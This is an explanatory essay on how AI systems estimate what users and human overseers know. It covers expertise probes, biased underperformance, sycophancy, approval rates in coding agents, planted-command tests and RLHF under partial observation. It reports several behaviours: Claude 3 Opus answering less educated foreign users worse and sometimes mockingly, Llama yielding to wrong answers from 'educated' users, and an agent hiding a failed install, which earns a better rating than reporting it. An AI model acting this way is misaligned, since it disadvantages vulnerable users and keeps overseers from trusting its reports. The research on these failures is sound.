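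But the expertise score also shifted with facts that shouldn't matter. Gemma-2-9B had high scores for users described as low-income, Hispanic or Black, while a smaller Gemma model had a different pattern. The paper is inconsistent about whether the differences by race and gender were statistically significant. The evidence on income is clearer, because the reading level of the answers also changed with income in all three models. Stating a relevant occupation generally reduced these differences, though for Gemma-2-9B it often increased the variation in expertise scores.

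The expertise direction still comes from what people claim about themselves, and in Kostric and colleagues' study, shoppers' ratings of their own expertise were only weakly related to their test scores. Nobody seems to have published a probe trained on tested knowledge. Someone could run the conversations from the shopping study through an open model, train a probe on the test scores and see whether it beats the modest results that language models achieved from the text.

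Most of these studies used small open models, but larger ones contain similar information. In a method published in Transformer Circuits Thread, an online research journal, one language model describes another's activations in words, and a separate model tries to reconstruct the activations from that description. When applied to Claude models up to Opus 4.6, the method revealed information about user traits such as gender.

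### The same question from different people

*LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2026) tested early-2024 versions of GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B on 1,817 multiple-choice questions. Before each question came a short first-person biography, which varied the user's education, English proficiency and country of origin. Of the questions, 1,000 came from SciQ, a collection of school science questions, and 817 from TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions.

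In one test, researchers wrote biographies with the same hobbies and interests but different levels of education. The table gives the percentage of questions each model answered correctly.

| Model and questions | No biography | US, educated | Iran, educated | US, less educated | Iran, less educated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, SciQ | 96.2 | 95.4 | 96.0 | 96.2 | 95.4 |
| GPT-4, TruthfulQA | 81.0 | 79.9 | 80.4 | 79.1 | 80.2 |
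| Claude 3 Opus, SciQ | 95.6 | 94.1 | 94.8 | 91.7 | 69.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus, TruthfulQA | 78.2 | 76.5 | 77.4 | 74.1 | 66.2 |
| Llama 3 8B, SciQ | 88.7 | 67.4 | 77.0 | 74.3 | 66.0 |
| Llama 3 8B, TruthfulQA | 44.1 | 48.5 | 48.4 | 45.7 | 50.1 |

Claude's results show the clearest harm. It missed about three in ten science questions when the user was described as a less educated Iranian, but got nearly all of them right when given no biography. Adapting to the user can't justify these errors, because a multiple-choice question has the same right answer for everyone. An assistant does have good reasons to explain an answer differently to different people, and *Who's Asking?* (2025) includes a measure of whether an answer's complexity fits the user's described knowledge.

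Claude also refused more often. Averaged over both sets of questions, it declined to answer 10.9 percent of the time for less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6 percent without a biography and 3.0 percent for less educated Americans. In some refusals it said it couldn't give a confident answer because of the background the user had shared, though it answered the same question correctly for others. Poole-Dayan and colleagues read the refusals and found condescending or mocking language in 43.7 percent of Claude's replies to less educated users, and in under 1 percent for educated users. The accuracy figures count refusals as failures, so refusals explain part of Claude's drop, but probably not all of it.

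The results for the other two models are weaker evidence that less educated users get worse answers. GPT-4's differences in this test were too small to be significant. In another test with different biographies, its score on the science questions fell from 96.2 percent to between 93.1 and 94.1 percent for less educated users from the US, Iran and China. Llama did worse on science with every biography in the table, and it scored lower for the educated American than for the less educated one. Its best score on TruthfulQA was for the less educated Iranian.

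Llama's science score also varied greatly between biographies of similar people. It scored 89 and 90 percent with biographies adapted from those of real doctoral students in the US, but 67 percent with the educated American in the table. So its score depended at least as much on the wording as on the education described. Each group had only one or two biographies, so even thousands of questions can't show how the result would change with another description of the same kind of person. The firmest finding is that Claude 3 Opus did worse for less educated foreign users, because the drop appeared with several biographies.

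Claude may also have made some of the errors because it was imitating the person in the biography, who wouldn't know the right answers. That would be a less sinister explanation, though a user who wanted an answer would still be badly served. The biography was in the first person, came directly before the question, and had no instruction about how to use it. Some of Claude's mocking replies were in exaggerated dialect, as though it were playing the person described. Against this, Li and colleagues' weak-student instructions barely lowered models' exam scores, though they tested different models.

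Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that training on people's preferences could contribute to the problem, though their experiment doesn't test this. Raters who don't know a subject may reward answers that confirm what they already believe, which would teach a model to give less accurate answers to people like them.

Few users describe their background to an assistant, although a memory feature may store such details. More often, the model can judge users only by how they write. *Lost in Translation* (2026) examined how the fluency of a prompt affects the reply. Prompts with better content, organisation and vocabulary tended to get more proficient replies, while those with better grammar and mechanics tended to get slightly less proficient ones. A language model scored both the prompts and the replies, and a better-written reply isn't necessarily more accurate.

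### Giving way to an educated user

An assistant's view of a user can also affect how it responds when they disagree. *Llama will abandon a correct answer if it thinks you're educated*, a 2026 blog post, used the dashboard's probes to steer Llama-2-13b-chat. Each of 1,000 trials began with a school arithmetic problem and a correct answer from the model. The user then insisted, without giving a reason, that a particular wrong answer was right. In a follow-up, the model started with the wrong answer and the user supplied the right one.

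| Steering | Gave up a right answer | Gave up a wrong answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 86% | 24 points |
| Towards "educated" | 97% | 99.5% | 2.5 points |
| Towards "uneducated" | 39% | 64% | 25 points |

An equally large push in a random direction changed almost nothing, so the effect came from the specific direction rather than from disturbing the model. The last column shows how much more readily Llama accepted a good correction than a bad one. Steering towards "uneducated" made it accept fewer corrections, but it still distinguished good ones from bad ones about as well as before. Steering towards "educated" made it accept nearly every correction.

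A commenter on the post, aphyer, objected that yielding to a competent user can be right. It may make sense for a coding assistant to defer to a good programmer but stand firm against someone who doesn't know the subject. On the figures above, the "educated" setting would end with more correct answers than the "uneducated" one if the user were right in more than about 62 percent of disagreements, and an experienced programmer arguing about their own code might well be right that often.

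The author replied that Llama showed no sign of working out who was right. The user gave no argument, and the model's concessions were shortest in the condition where it conceded most often, which suggests that it didn't recheck the sum. The author would let a user's apparent competence affect whether the model rechecks, but base the final answer on the check. That is convincing for arithmetic, which is easy to check, though many disagreements are harder to settle. Llama's behaviour also disadvantaged users it treated as uneducated, whose valid corrections it rejected 36 percent of the time.

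Steering may exaggerate what happens in real conversations, because it can push activations further than anything a user would type. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) tested a more realistic cue by having users describe themselves as beginners, intermediate or advanced. This changed each model's rate of agreement with wrong opinions by no more than 4.4 percent. Stating a wrong opinion had a much larger effect, with models agreeing 63.7 percent of the time on average. Llama-2's strong reaction to "educated" may therefore be specific to that model or to steering. A direction for education may also carry associations, such as social status, that a claim to be advanced doesn't.

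*Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) compares prompts in which users claim to be experts in the subject, experts in a different subject, or not experts. This comparison could help show whether a model responds to users' status or to their relevant knowledge. A model that deferred equally to both kinds of expert would be responding to status.

Recent models can respond to who a user is as well as to what the user claims. Coding tools such as Claude Code put the user's e-mail address in the model's context. In *User awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues found that when models including Claude Sonnet 5 inferred that the user was a recognised AI researcher, they could be less suspicious of potentially harmful requests and report less confidence about their own behaviour. The effects differed between models and between researchers. They concern reputation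 more than tested knowledge, but they show that a user's apparent identity still affects models much newer than Llama-2.

### Records from Bing Copilot

Palta, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2025), in *Speaking the Right Language*, studied what happens outside experiments, using 25,033 English conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot from June 2024. Each had at least two turns and concerned a subject where expertise might matter, such as programming, business or biology. GPT-4-Turbo gave every conversation three labels on a five-point scale:

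- the user's expertise, judged from the user's messages alone
- the assistant's expertise, judged from its replies alone
- the "gauged" expertise of the user, meaning the level at which the replies seemed to be aimed, also judged from the replies alone.

The table shows the percentage of conversations with each label.

| Whose expertise | Novice | Beginner | Intermediate | Proficient | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
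| User | 63.9 | 12.6 | 16.7 | 5.2 | 1.6 |
| User, as gauged from replies | 25.7 | 14.7 | 37.2 | 21.3 | 1.1 |
| Assistant | 17.3 | 3.7 | 1.7 | 34.9 | 42.4 |

Copilot answered at a proficient or expert level in 77 percent of conversations, while GPT-4-Turbo rated only about 7 percent of users that high. The replies seemed aimed above the user's level in 57.4 percent of conversations and below it in 4.2 percent. If these labels are right, Copilot overestimated its users far more often than it underestimated them. Similarly, models tend to underestimate how hard people find exam questions.

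The user labels are doubtful, however. GPT-4-Turbo had to choose one of the five levels, with no option to report too little evidence, and its instructions associated novices with vague or general questions. It could easily have labeled an accountant a novice for typing a brief question about tax. The gauged label may not reflect any estimate of the user. If Copilot wrote to everyone in the same technical style, its replies would seem aimed at knowledgeable users.

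Three of the researchers checked the labels by reading 50 conversations each. They found five levels very hard to distinguish, so they used three, and they agreed with a three-level version of the classifier at least 70 percent of the time. If that version merged novices with beginners, always answering "beginner" would match about 76 percent of its user labels. No two people labelled the same conversation, so the check doesn't show how well people agree with one another. No user took a test, so even perfect agreement would show only that GPT-4-Turbo judged messages as a human reader would.

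Palta and colleagues then compared the labels with user satisfaction, which a language model also scored from the conversation on a scale from −100 to 100. Satisfaction fell as the user's level rose above the assistant's. This gap accounted for 11 percent of the variation in satisfaction scores, and its correlation with satisfaction was −0.29 for complex tasks and −0.04 for simple ones. Aiming replies below the user's level accounted for 3 percent of the variation.

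These links don't show that a mismatch in expertise causes dissatisfaction, as Palta and colleagues acknowledge. The assistant's labels cluster at the two ends of the scale, which suggests many of its "novice" replies were refusals, failures or brief remarks. Users would dislike those whatever their expertise. The subject of the conversation also matters, since satisfaction averaged −11 for mathematics and logic, compared with about 20 for professional writing.

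The results for novices are also unsettled. Palta and colleagues report that expert-level replies were associated with a better experience whatever the user's level. Microsoft's *Engagement, user expertise, and satisfaction*, which applied the same kind of classifiers to Copilot conversations from August and September 2024, found that novices were the least satisfied group regardless of the assistant's level. Both could be true if expert replies helped novices a little but still left them less satisfied than everyone else. However, when Palta and colleagues counted the words users wrote, they found that novices and beginners wrote more when the assistant replied at a similar level, though people may write more out of interest or confusion.

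Satisfaction and length don't measure whether the user understood the answer. A novice may be satisfied with an expert explanation they can't follow, and the Turkish pupils who used plain GPT-4 didn't notice that they had learned less. Palta and colleagues call for experiments that vary the level of the assistant's answers and measure satisfaction. Adding a short test afterwards, taken without the assistant, would show which level of explanation helps people learn, depending on what they already know.

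## Judging whether a human overseer understands

An AI agent that writes code or manages files often has to ask a person before it acts. This person, its overseer, checks, corrects or approves what the agent does. The check does little good if the overseer doesn't understand the proposal, so an agent that relies on it has to judge whether the person understands, much as a tutor does, but from poorer evidence.

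An AI agent usually has less evidence of what an overseer understands than a tutoring program has of what a student understands. The tutoring program sets questions and has an answer key, but employers rarely test overseers on what they approve, and overseers usually answer requests by clicking "yes". The agent may also be unable to tell whether a refusal reflects a misunderstanding, because it may know more than the overseer about the technical details and less about the circumstances. For example, a reviewer who refuses to let an agent restart a database may not realise that the restart is harmless, or may know that a colleague is halfway through a backup.

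### How little an approval shows

The equivalent of BKT's guess rate is the chance that an overseer approves a proposal they don't understand. Suppose an overseer approves 95 percent of the proposals they understand and 90 percent of those they don't. If the agent starts with a 50 percent estimate that the overseer understands, one approval raises it to 0.475 / (0.475 + 0.45), or about 51 percent. With the guess rate of 0.30 from the first section, a right answer would have raised the same 50 percent estimate to 76 percent.

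Even if every request tested the same piece of knowledge, an overseer would need 55 approvals in a row to pass the tutors' usual cutoff of 95 percent. Someone who clicked "yes" every time without reading would reach it as fast as anyone could.

A refusal would lower the estimate to 33 percent, because this overseer refuses proposals more often when they don't understand them. But refusing a harmful proposal for the right reason is good evidence of understanding. So the agent can't properly interpret an approval or a refusal without knowing whether the proposal was sound.

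A high overall approval rate also limits how much an approval can show about understanding. By Bayes' theorem, the estimated probability that a user understands a request can't, after an approval, exceed the earlier estimate divided by the approval rate. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, accepted 93 percent of its permission prompts, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97 percent. At 97 percent, one approval can raise an estimate of 50 percent to at most 51.5 percent, even if people who understand a request always approve it.

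Users rejected 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval, so the same limit for a plan is 82 percent. Understanding could therefore affect the decision much more, but the rejections don't show that it does, because people also reject plans after changing their minds about what they want.

By June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule that let some shell commands run without separate approval. A command that runs under such a rule provides no new evidence about what its overseer understands.

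### Commands planted to test reviewers

A 97 percent approval rate would be reasonable if nearly all the requests were safe. To find out how people respond to an unsafe request, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text had changed, so approving it ran nothing dangerous.

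Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused the command. The refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. The 55 approvals in the earlier calculation would therefore extend into the period when people were paying least attention.

If everyone who understood the command refused it, and everyone else refused 3 percent of prompts regardless of content, then about 11 percent of the testers understood the command when they decided whether to approve it. Many of the others might have recognised the danger if asked directly what the command did.

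The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, though not on what. They were working in a test environment with none of their own projects at risk, so they might have been more careful at work. Anthropic also published the figures to support replacing most prompts with an automated check, which blocked 89 percent of the same commands. But people approve harmful actions in real work too. Among sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, a language model judged that 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database.

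### Whether reviewers understand the code they accept

Approving a finished program takes more understanding than approving one command, because the reviewer may later have to repair or change it. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026), 33 developers rated their understanding of AI-generated code only slightly lower than their understanding of code they had written themselves, and about half reported no difference. But in later interviews, all 33 agreed they generally understand generated code less well than their own. Nine said they usually understand it poorly and that it feels more like a stranger's code. The same person could therefore give an agent different answers depending on whether it asked about a particular piece of code or about generated code in general.

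*(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) compared developers who used a chatbot with those who used a coding agent, which edits the files itself. Agent users who reviewed each file understood the resulting code better than those who accepted edits automatically, but still less well, on average, than chatbot users. The way someone approves code is therefore some evidence of how well they understand it, though careful reviewers may have been better programmers to begin with. Agent users also understood the code better when it was shorter and had fewer comments. Concise code may be easier to follow, or people who understood the task may have asked for less.

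Explanations may help reviewers less than one would expect. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) tested 86 Python programmers on assertions, which are statements of what must be true at some point in a program, such as that a list is in order after a sorting step. The programmers were poor and overconfident judges of whether the assertions were correct and complete, and explanations in plain language gave no overall benefit. An assertion is much like a step in an argument, so the result is a reason to doubt that someone who has read an AI's reasoning and agreed with it has also checked it.

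Reviewers can also scrutinize code less when it looks polished. Some practitioners quoted in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) described colleagues who approve AI code faster because it looks professional. They also complained that nobody can tell them why the code is written as it is, since no human author had a design in mind. These are opinions rather than measurements, but they suggest that quick approval of polished code is especially weak evidence that the reviewer understands it.

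Some teams accept code they know they don't understand. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) calls this "comprehension debt". One developer described handing a bug back to the AI because people couldn't follow the code, then running tests to check that everything still worked. Approval from such a team may mean only that the code passed its tests, which can be a sensible reason to approve it but isn't evidence that anyone could explain it.

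### Ratings based on a mistaken belief

Developers also train models on people's judgements. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), human evaluators compare a model's outputs, and training strengthens the behaviour they prefer. Standard RLHF assumes that the evaluators saw everything relevant. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out what happens when evaluators see only part of the relevant information.

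In their model, a person sees a log and assigns a probability to each course of events that could have produced it. The log's apparent value is the average of the values the person places on those courses of events, weighted by their probabilities. When the person compares two logs, the chance of preferring one rises with the difference in apparent value, following the same S-shaped curve as in the Rasch model. The person's beliefs can be badly wrong, as long as the probabilities add up to 1, but the model assumes that the person has fixed values and averages them correctly.

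One of their examples can be simplified to two outcomes. An agent has to install a graphics driver and then a second package that needs it. The log reports only that the driver installed. Either the agent stopped there, which is worth 1 to the overseer, or the second installation failed and the agent had switched off the error messages, which is worth −5. If the overseer gives the hidden failure a probability of p, the apparent value is:

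(1 − p) × 1 + p × (−5) = 1 − 6p

An overseer who puts the probability p of a hidden failure at 0.1 would rate the log at 0.4. If the installation did fail, standard RLHF would still use that 0.4, even though the overseer would rate the outcome at −5 if they knew about it. A failure that the agent reported would get −4. Hiding a failure therefore gets a better rating than reporting it unless p is above 5/6, or about 0.83.

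Suppose a system tries to infer what the overseer believed from a rating of −2. Several combinations of beliefs and values would produce that rating.

| Probability given to a hidden failure | Value of stopping | Value of a hidden failure | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1 | −5 | −2 |
| 0.30 | 1 | −9 | −2 |
| 0.75 | 1 | −3 | −2 |
| 0.50 | −5 | 1 | −2 |

The first three overseers have different beliefs about what happened. The overseer at 0.30 thinks a hidden failure is fairly unlikely but would mind it very much, while the one at 0.75 expects a failure and would mind it less. Lang and colleagues note that a system can't learn both a person's values and how that person makes choices without further assumptions.

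Knowing the belief doesn't always reveal the values either. The overseer in the last row has the same belief as the one in the first row but would prefer a hidden failure to stopping. Moving six points of value from one outcome to the other leaves the average unchanged when both are equally likely. Even with unlimited comparisons and a correct model of the person's beliefs, a system can learn their values only up to a constant and up to changes like this one, which average to zero for every log the person might see. Lang and colleagues call the set of such changes the ambiguity. Some tasks have no such changes because other logs supply the missing information. For example, if another log made it certain that the agent had stopped, the overseer's rating of 1 for that log would rule out the last row, and a known belief of 0.50 would then put the hidden failure at −5.

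In four experiments with a simulated person, standard RLHF never found the best behaviour. Training with a correct belief model found it in three, though Lang and colleagues attributed one of those successes to luck because some ambiguity remained. They also proved that without ambiguity, a small error in the belief model causes only a small error in the inferred values.

These results concern inferring values from known beliefs, but an agent judging whether its overseer understands has to infer beliefs from known values. If it knew that the overseer valued the two outcomes at 1 and −5, a rating of −2 would imply that the overseer gave each a probability of 0.50. Learning those values requires ratings from cases where the overseer plainly saw what happened, and a "yes" contains far less information than a numerical rating.

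### Vulnerabilities that an evaluator misses

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes a person's belief as a list of features they think are present, such as "this code is valid" or "this code has a security hole". The person's rating is the sum of the values of those features. This description doesn't require the person to form a probability for every possible course of events, which nobody does in a long software task. It also covers an evaluator who sees all the code but doesn't understand it.

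In one example, an evaluator rates four pieces of code without noticing that one has a security hole. The ratings would be the same whether the evaluator hated security holes, liked them or didn't care. A system inferring the evaluator's values from these ratings could even conclude that security holes are desirable.

Adding one piece of code with a hole that the evaluator notices solves the problem. Suppose the evaluator gives 3 to a valid piece of code and −7 to a valid piece with an obvious hole, so the hole lowers the rating by 10. If the system knows that the evaluator missed the hole in another piece rated 3, it can correct that rating to −7. A good belief model can therefore recover what someone would have said with a better understanding, provided they sometimes notice each kind of problem.

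The hard part is knowing what the evaluator missed. Lang and Forré suggest prompting a capable model to think like a typical human evaluator, or using an earlier, weaker version of the model to approximate the evaluator's blind spots. They call this speculative and ran no experiments. The exam studies give reason for caution, because telling models to answer like weak students barely changed their scores. The proposal might work better because it uses a model's internal activations rather than its answers, but researchers would have to check it against evaluators whose understanding they had tested.

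The value of an accurate model of the evaluator's beliefs also depends on what the system is rewarded for. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) considers a system that is rewarded when its answer matches the evaluator's. Suppose the system is 90 percent sure that a program is unsafe and 80 percent sure that the evaluator will judge it safe. It can then expect a reward 80 percent of the time by answering "safe". The better the system predicts the evaluator's mistakes, the more often it will repeat them. Lang and Forré would instead use the same predictions to correct the evaluator's ratings.

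### Checks that make an approval informative

More ordinary approvals won't separate what people believe from what they want. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) proves a similar result for users with a confirmation bias, who discount bad outcomes and stick to their expectations. A system that only observes these users can never fully separate the bias from their preferences. A system can separate the two by setting the reward to zero for a series of trials, much as periods of rest let Kostanian and Beklaryan's formulas separate forgetting from learning. This method works for biases that depend on what the user believes, but can fail for fixed ones.

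The simplest way to test whether overseers understand what they approve is to plant an error in a request, like the one in Anthropic's study. Suppose overseers who understand a kind of task refuse 80 percent of planted errors, and those who don't refuse 10 percent. One planted error would then be far more informative than dozens of ordinary requests. If the estimated chance that an overseer understands the task starts at 50 percent, a refusal raises it to 89 percent and an approval lowers it to 18 percent.

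*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proposes "sentinel" tasks, which contain planted errors, to give people who check AI output a reason to do so carefully. The errors can be real ones that the AI made earlier, or new ones that resemble its usual mistakes. If people can easily tell which tasks are tests, they will save their attention for those. An overseer who catches planted errors has shown vigilance and some understanding of the kinds of error in the test, but could still miss a kind that nobody thought to plant.

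### Asking authors to explain their work

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, now asks for more direct evidence of understanding by requiring authors to explain each submitted paper on video. A published proof used to be good evidence that its authors understood it, because they could hardly have produced it otherwise. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says the conference made the change because AI tools have made it much easier to write papers on important open problems without understanding the problem or the field. In BKT's terms, these tools have raised the guess rate, the chance of producing a correct result without understanding it.

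Under STOC's 2027 *Call for Papers*, every author must be human and may appear on at most five submissions. Authors may use AI but must disclose any substantial use. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* specify a talk of 20 to 30 minutes that covers the problem, the main results, the ideas behind the proofs and the main difficulties. At least one author must give the talk and be visible in it. AI may help with the slides and editing, but the presentation can't be AI-generated. The conference treats a paper without a video as withdrawn.

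Reviewers don't have to watch the videos, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits. STOC's public list shows 1,665 submissions, about twice as many as in each of the previous two years. Watching every video once would take 555 to 833 hours, or roughly six to eight hours for each of the committee's 99 members.

A full explanation is harder to fake than an approval, and preparing one may show authors what they don't understand, as it did for the people who tried to explain how a zip works. But one of the committee's stated worries is that some authors can't answer basic questions about their papers, and a recorded talk includes no questions. An author could rehearse a script that an AI wrote. A good talk by one author is also weak evidence that the others understand the paper, and a poor talk may be due to nerves or weak English. The committee calls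 its policies experiments, and it could better judge the videos' value by comparing them with how well the same authors answer questions at the conference.

Hiring committees have more opportunity to ask questions. *How Will We Judge?* (Fortnow, 2026) quotes advice from a group of theory faculty on assessing candidates. They recommend considering at most three works from July 2026 onwards, chosen by the candidate, along with any number of earlier ones. They also want committees to test candidates' understanding of those works more thoroughly than before, for instance through a "chalk talk", in which the candidate explains the work at a blackboard and the audience can interrupt. An interviewer can ask what happens to a proof without one of its assumptions, or have the candidate apply the method to a new case.

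Fortnow considers the alternatives unreliable. Recommendation letters are usually as positive as their writers can honestly make them, and many now seem to be AI-generated. Candidates may also word their disclosures of AI use carefully once committees judge them on those disclosures. He suggests that an AI could interview candidates to check how well they understand their research and their part in it, though he suspects departments would be uneasy about leaving this to an AI. A department could first try it on its own faculty and compare the AI's verdicts with those of colleagues who had questioned the same people about the same papers.

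## Deciding whether to explain, ask, defer or act

An estimate of what someone knows matters only if it can change what an assistant does. Suppose an assistant is helping a user choose a mortgage and is about to use the term "variable rate". It estimates a probability p that the user understands the term, and has to decide whether to explain it.

### When to skip an explanation

Let m be the cost of leaving someone without an explanation they needed, and e the cost of giving an unneeded one. Skipping the explanation does harm only if the user doesn't understand, so its expected cost is (1 − p)m. Explaining wastes effort only if the user does understand, so its expected cost is pe. Skipping is the better choice when (1 − p)m is less than pe, which rearranges to:

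p > m / (m + e)

If wrongly skipping an explanation is 9 times as bad as giving an unneeded one, the assistant should skip it only when the probability that the person already understands is above 0.90. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 0.50. A tutoring program that moves pupils on at 0.95 in effect treats a missed gap as 19 times as bad as unneeded practice.

Beck and Chang's three sets of parameters fit a class's average results equally well, but gave estimates of 1.00, 0.68 and 0.12 for a pupil after the same right answer. These estimates lead to different decisions when m is 9 and e is 1.

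| Assumption | Estimate | Expected cost of skipping | Expected cost of explaining | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guessing | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | Skip |
| Some guessing | 0.68 | 2.88 | 0.68 | Explain |
| Heavy guessing | 0.12 | 7.92 | 0.12 | Explain |

Assuming no guessing when guessing is heavy is much worse than the opposite mistake. It leads the software to skip the explanation, with an expected loss of 7.92 instead of 0.12, while the opposite mistake gives an expected loss of 1 instead of 0. A designer who thought the three sets equally likely would have an average estimate of 0.60 and should explain. An estimate of exactly 1.00 is dangerous because it justifies skipping the explanation however large m is.

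Nobody has measured the harm from a missing explanation (m) or an unneeded one (e) for most conversations, but a rough judgement is often enough. If the assistant estimates a 0.68 probability that the person already understands, it should explain whenever a missing explanation would do more than about 2.1 times as much harm as an unneeded one. That is clearly the case for a mortgage and probably not for a film recommendation.

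### What a question is worth

The assistant can also ask a diagnostic question before deciding. The effect of an answer is easiest to calculate using the odds that the person knows the material, p / (1 − p). A right answer multiplies these odds by (1 − S) / G, where S is the slip rate and G is the guess rate.

With the earlier values of 0.30 for G and 0.05 for S, an estimate that starts at even odds rises to 76 percent after one right answer, 91 after two, 97 after three and 99 after four. If G is 0.05, each right answer multiplies the odds by 19, so two are enough to reach 99 percent. A user can easily say yes to "Do you know what a variable rate is?" without understanding it. Bluffing is harder when the question is what would happen to the monthly payment if interest rates rose, and harder still when the user has to explain why.

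This calculation assumes that the answers are independent once we know whether the person understands. Benny's weren't, because one wrong rule produced all his right answers in multiplication. Four right answers from such a rule justify an estimate of at most 76 percent, not 99. Answers are also not independent when a person looks them all up in one place, or when the assistant's last message contained them all. Asking about different consequences of an idea is therefore better than asking several versions of one question.

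A question is worth asking only if some answer would change the decision. With even odds again, m at 9 and e at 1, an assistant that doesn't ask should explain, at an expected loss of 0.50. If the question has a guess rate of 0.30, a right answer raises the estimate that the user knows the material to only 76 percent. That is below the 90 percent needed to skip the explanation, so the assistant would explain whatever the answer, and asking has no value. With a guess rate of 0.05, a right answer raises the estimate to 95 percent, and the assistant can skip the explanation. Asking then lowers the expected loss to 0.25, so it is worthwhile if the burden on the user is less than a quarter of that of an unneeded explanation.

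*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies this reasoning to language-model agents by weighing the expected gain from a question against the effort of answering it. Its method did at least as well as the best hand-tuned alternatives across four kinds of task, including medical diagnosis and booking flights. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system that lists what a user might mean, simulates the possible answers to a question, and asks only if the expected improvement outweighs the burden of asking. On household tasks, it satisfied 56 to 59 percent of users' preferences, compared with 44 percent for a model trained to ask clarifying questions, and it asked roughly one-fifth as many questions.

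Those users were simulated, and the questions were about what they wanted, not what they knew. The difference matters because Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also found that asking is often pointless when the user can easily correct the assistant afterwards. People usually notice when they get the wrong flight, but someone who doesn't understand variable rates may not notice that an explanation is missing until the payments go up.

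Language models don't reliably make these choices well on their own. In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) gave seven models 324 three-stage scenarios. In each one, the model worked with an unreliable partner and could rely on it, test it or help it. The scenarios stated every probability and cost, so the researchers could calculate the best action. GPT-5.6 Sol chose the best action at every stage in 96.9 percent of the scenarios. The other six models often ran tests they didn't need. Claude Sonnet 5 tested its partner in 29 of 32 scenarios where testing wasn't worthwhile, and Gemini 3.8 Flash did so in 26. Across all the models, 61 of the 108 unneeded tests couldn't have improved any later decision.

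For some scenarios, Chu and Huang also gave the models the exact probabilities that the evidence implied. This corrected some mistakes and introduced others. Better estimates of what people know may therefore help less than hoped unless the decisions based on them also improve.

### Whether tutors use what they infer

*Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* audits 88 studies of language-model tutoring. Only 20 of them include an explicit estimate of the learner's knowledge, misconceptions, goals or feelings. In 14 of those, the estimate changes what the tutor does next. Nine of those 14 also have an explicit teaching strategy and a measured outcome for the learner or the task.

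Most tutors that estimate a learner's state use the estimate, but most studies don't include one. The counts may be slightly low, because the auditors marked unclear cases as absent. Some of the 88 studies are also benchmarks or tests of a single component, which were not meant to cover the whole path. There is even less evidence about learning, since only ten studies measured what real people learned, and only one of those tested whether the learning lasted or carried over to new material.

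The audit describes an encouraging five-month trial in high schools, in which a tutor chose each pupil's next exercise from signs of how the pupil was doing. These pupils did better on a final exam taken without help than pupils who got the exercises in a fixed order.

Researchers can test whether an AI tutor responds to a learner by changing the information it gets about the learner and checking whether its reply changes. Borchers and Shou (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Match Tutoring System Adaptivity?*, did this with 75 moments from sessions in which children solved equations with a parent's help. They removed one kind of information at a time, such as the child's mistakes or the skills involved, and compared the meaning of the replies before and after. Llama3-70B changed its replies significantly only when the mistakes were removed. The other two models, including GPT-4o, showed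 no significant change whichever kind of information was removed.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, in both directions. With 15 comparisons, one significant result could easily be due to chance. But the test was very strict, because it compared two replies about the same equation with randomly paired replies, which were usually about different equations. A tutor could change its advice considerably and still fail, because both replies would be about the same equation.

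More recent models have trouble deciding what to teach even when they are told exactly what a learner can do. Steiner and Hochweber (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Next-Step Recommendations with Knowledge Space Theory*, described 50 possible states of knowledge about linear functions to six models in September 2026. Each model had to list every task the learner was ready for, meaning the learner had mastered all its prerequisites but not the task itself. Given only descriptions of the tasks, the models produced exactly the right list 61.3 percent of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, did so 76 percent of the time.

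When Steiner and Hochweber supplied the prerequisites, the average rose to 96.3 percent. Telling the models to work out the prerequisites first hardly helped (the average was 62.8 percent), and on tasks about slope it lowered the score from 36.4 to 25.8 percent. Some of the errors may be reasonable disagreements with the Swiss curriculum about what should come first. Still, an ordinary program can calculate the list perfectly from the prerequisites and the learner's state, so a developer who has both doesn't need a language model for this step. That fits Tio and colleagues' finding that tutors did better when a small separate program chose the topics.

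*Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?* (Harootonian, 2026) tested teaching in a simpler setting. The teacher watched a learner take a route through a network of paths with rewards, then revealed one connection that the learner seemed not to know about. Most models taught about as well as people. Prompting the models to think about what the learner was missing didn't reliably improve their later teaching, although they followed the prompts.

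### When the person is more likely to be right

Sometimes a system should use its estimate of what a person knows to leave a decision to them. In methods known as learning to defer, one model makes a prediction for each case, and another part of the system, the rejector, decides whether to use it or pass the case to a human. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) gives the ideal rule, which is to defer when the probability that the human is right is higher than the model's probability for its own best answer. If a model is 80 percent sure of its reading of a scan, and a particular radiologist reads such scans correctly 85 percent of the time, the radiologist should decide.

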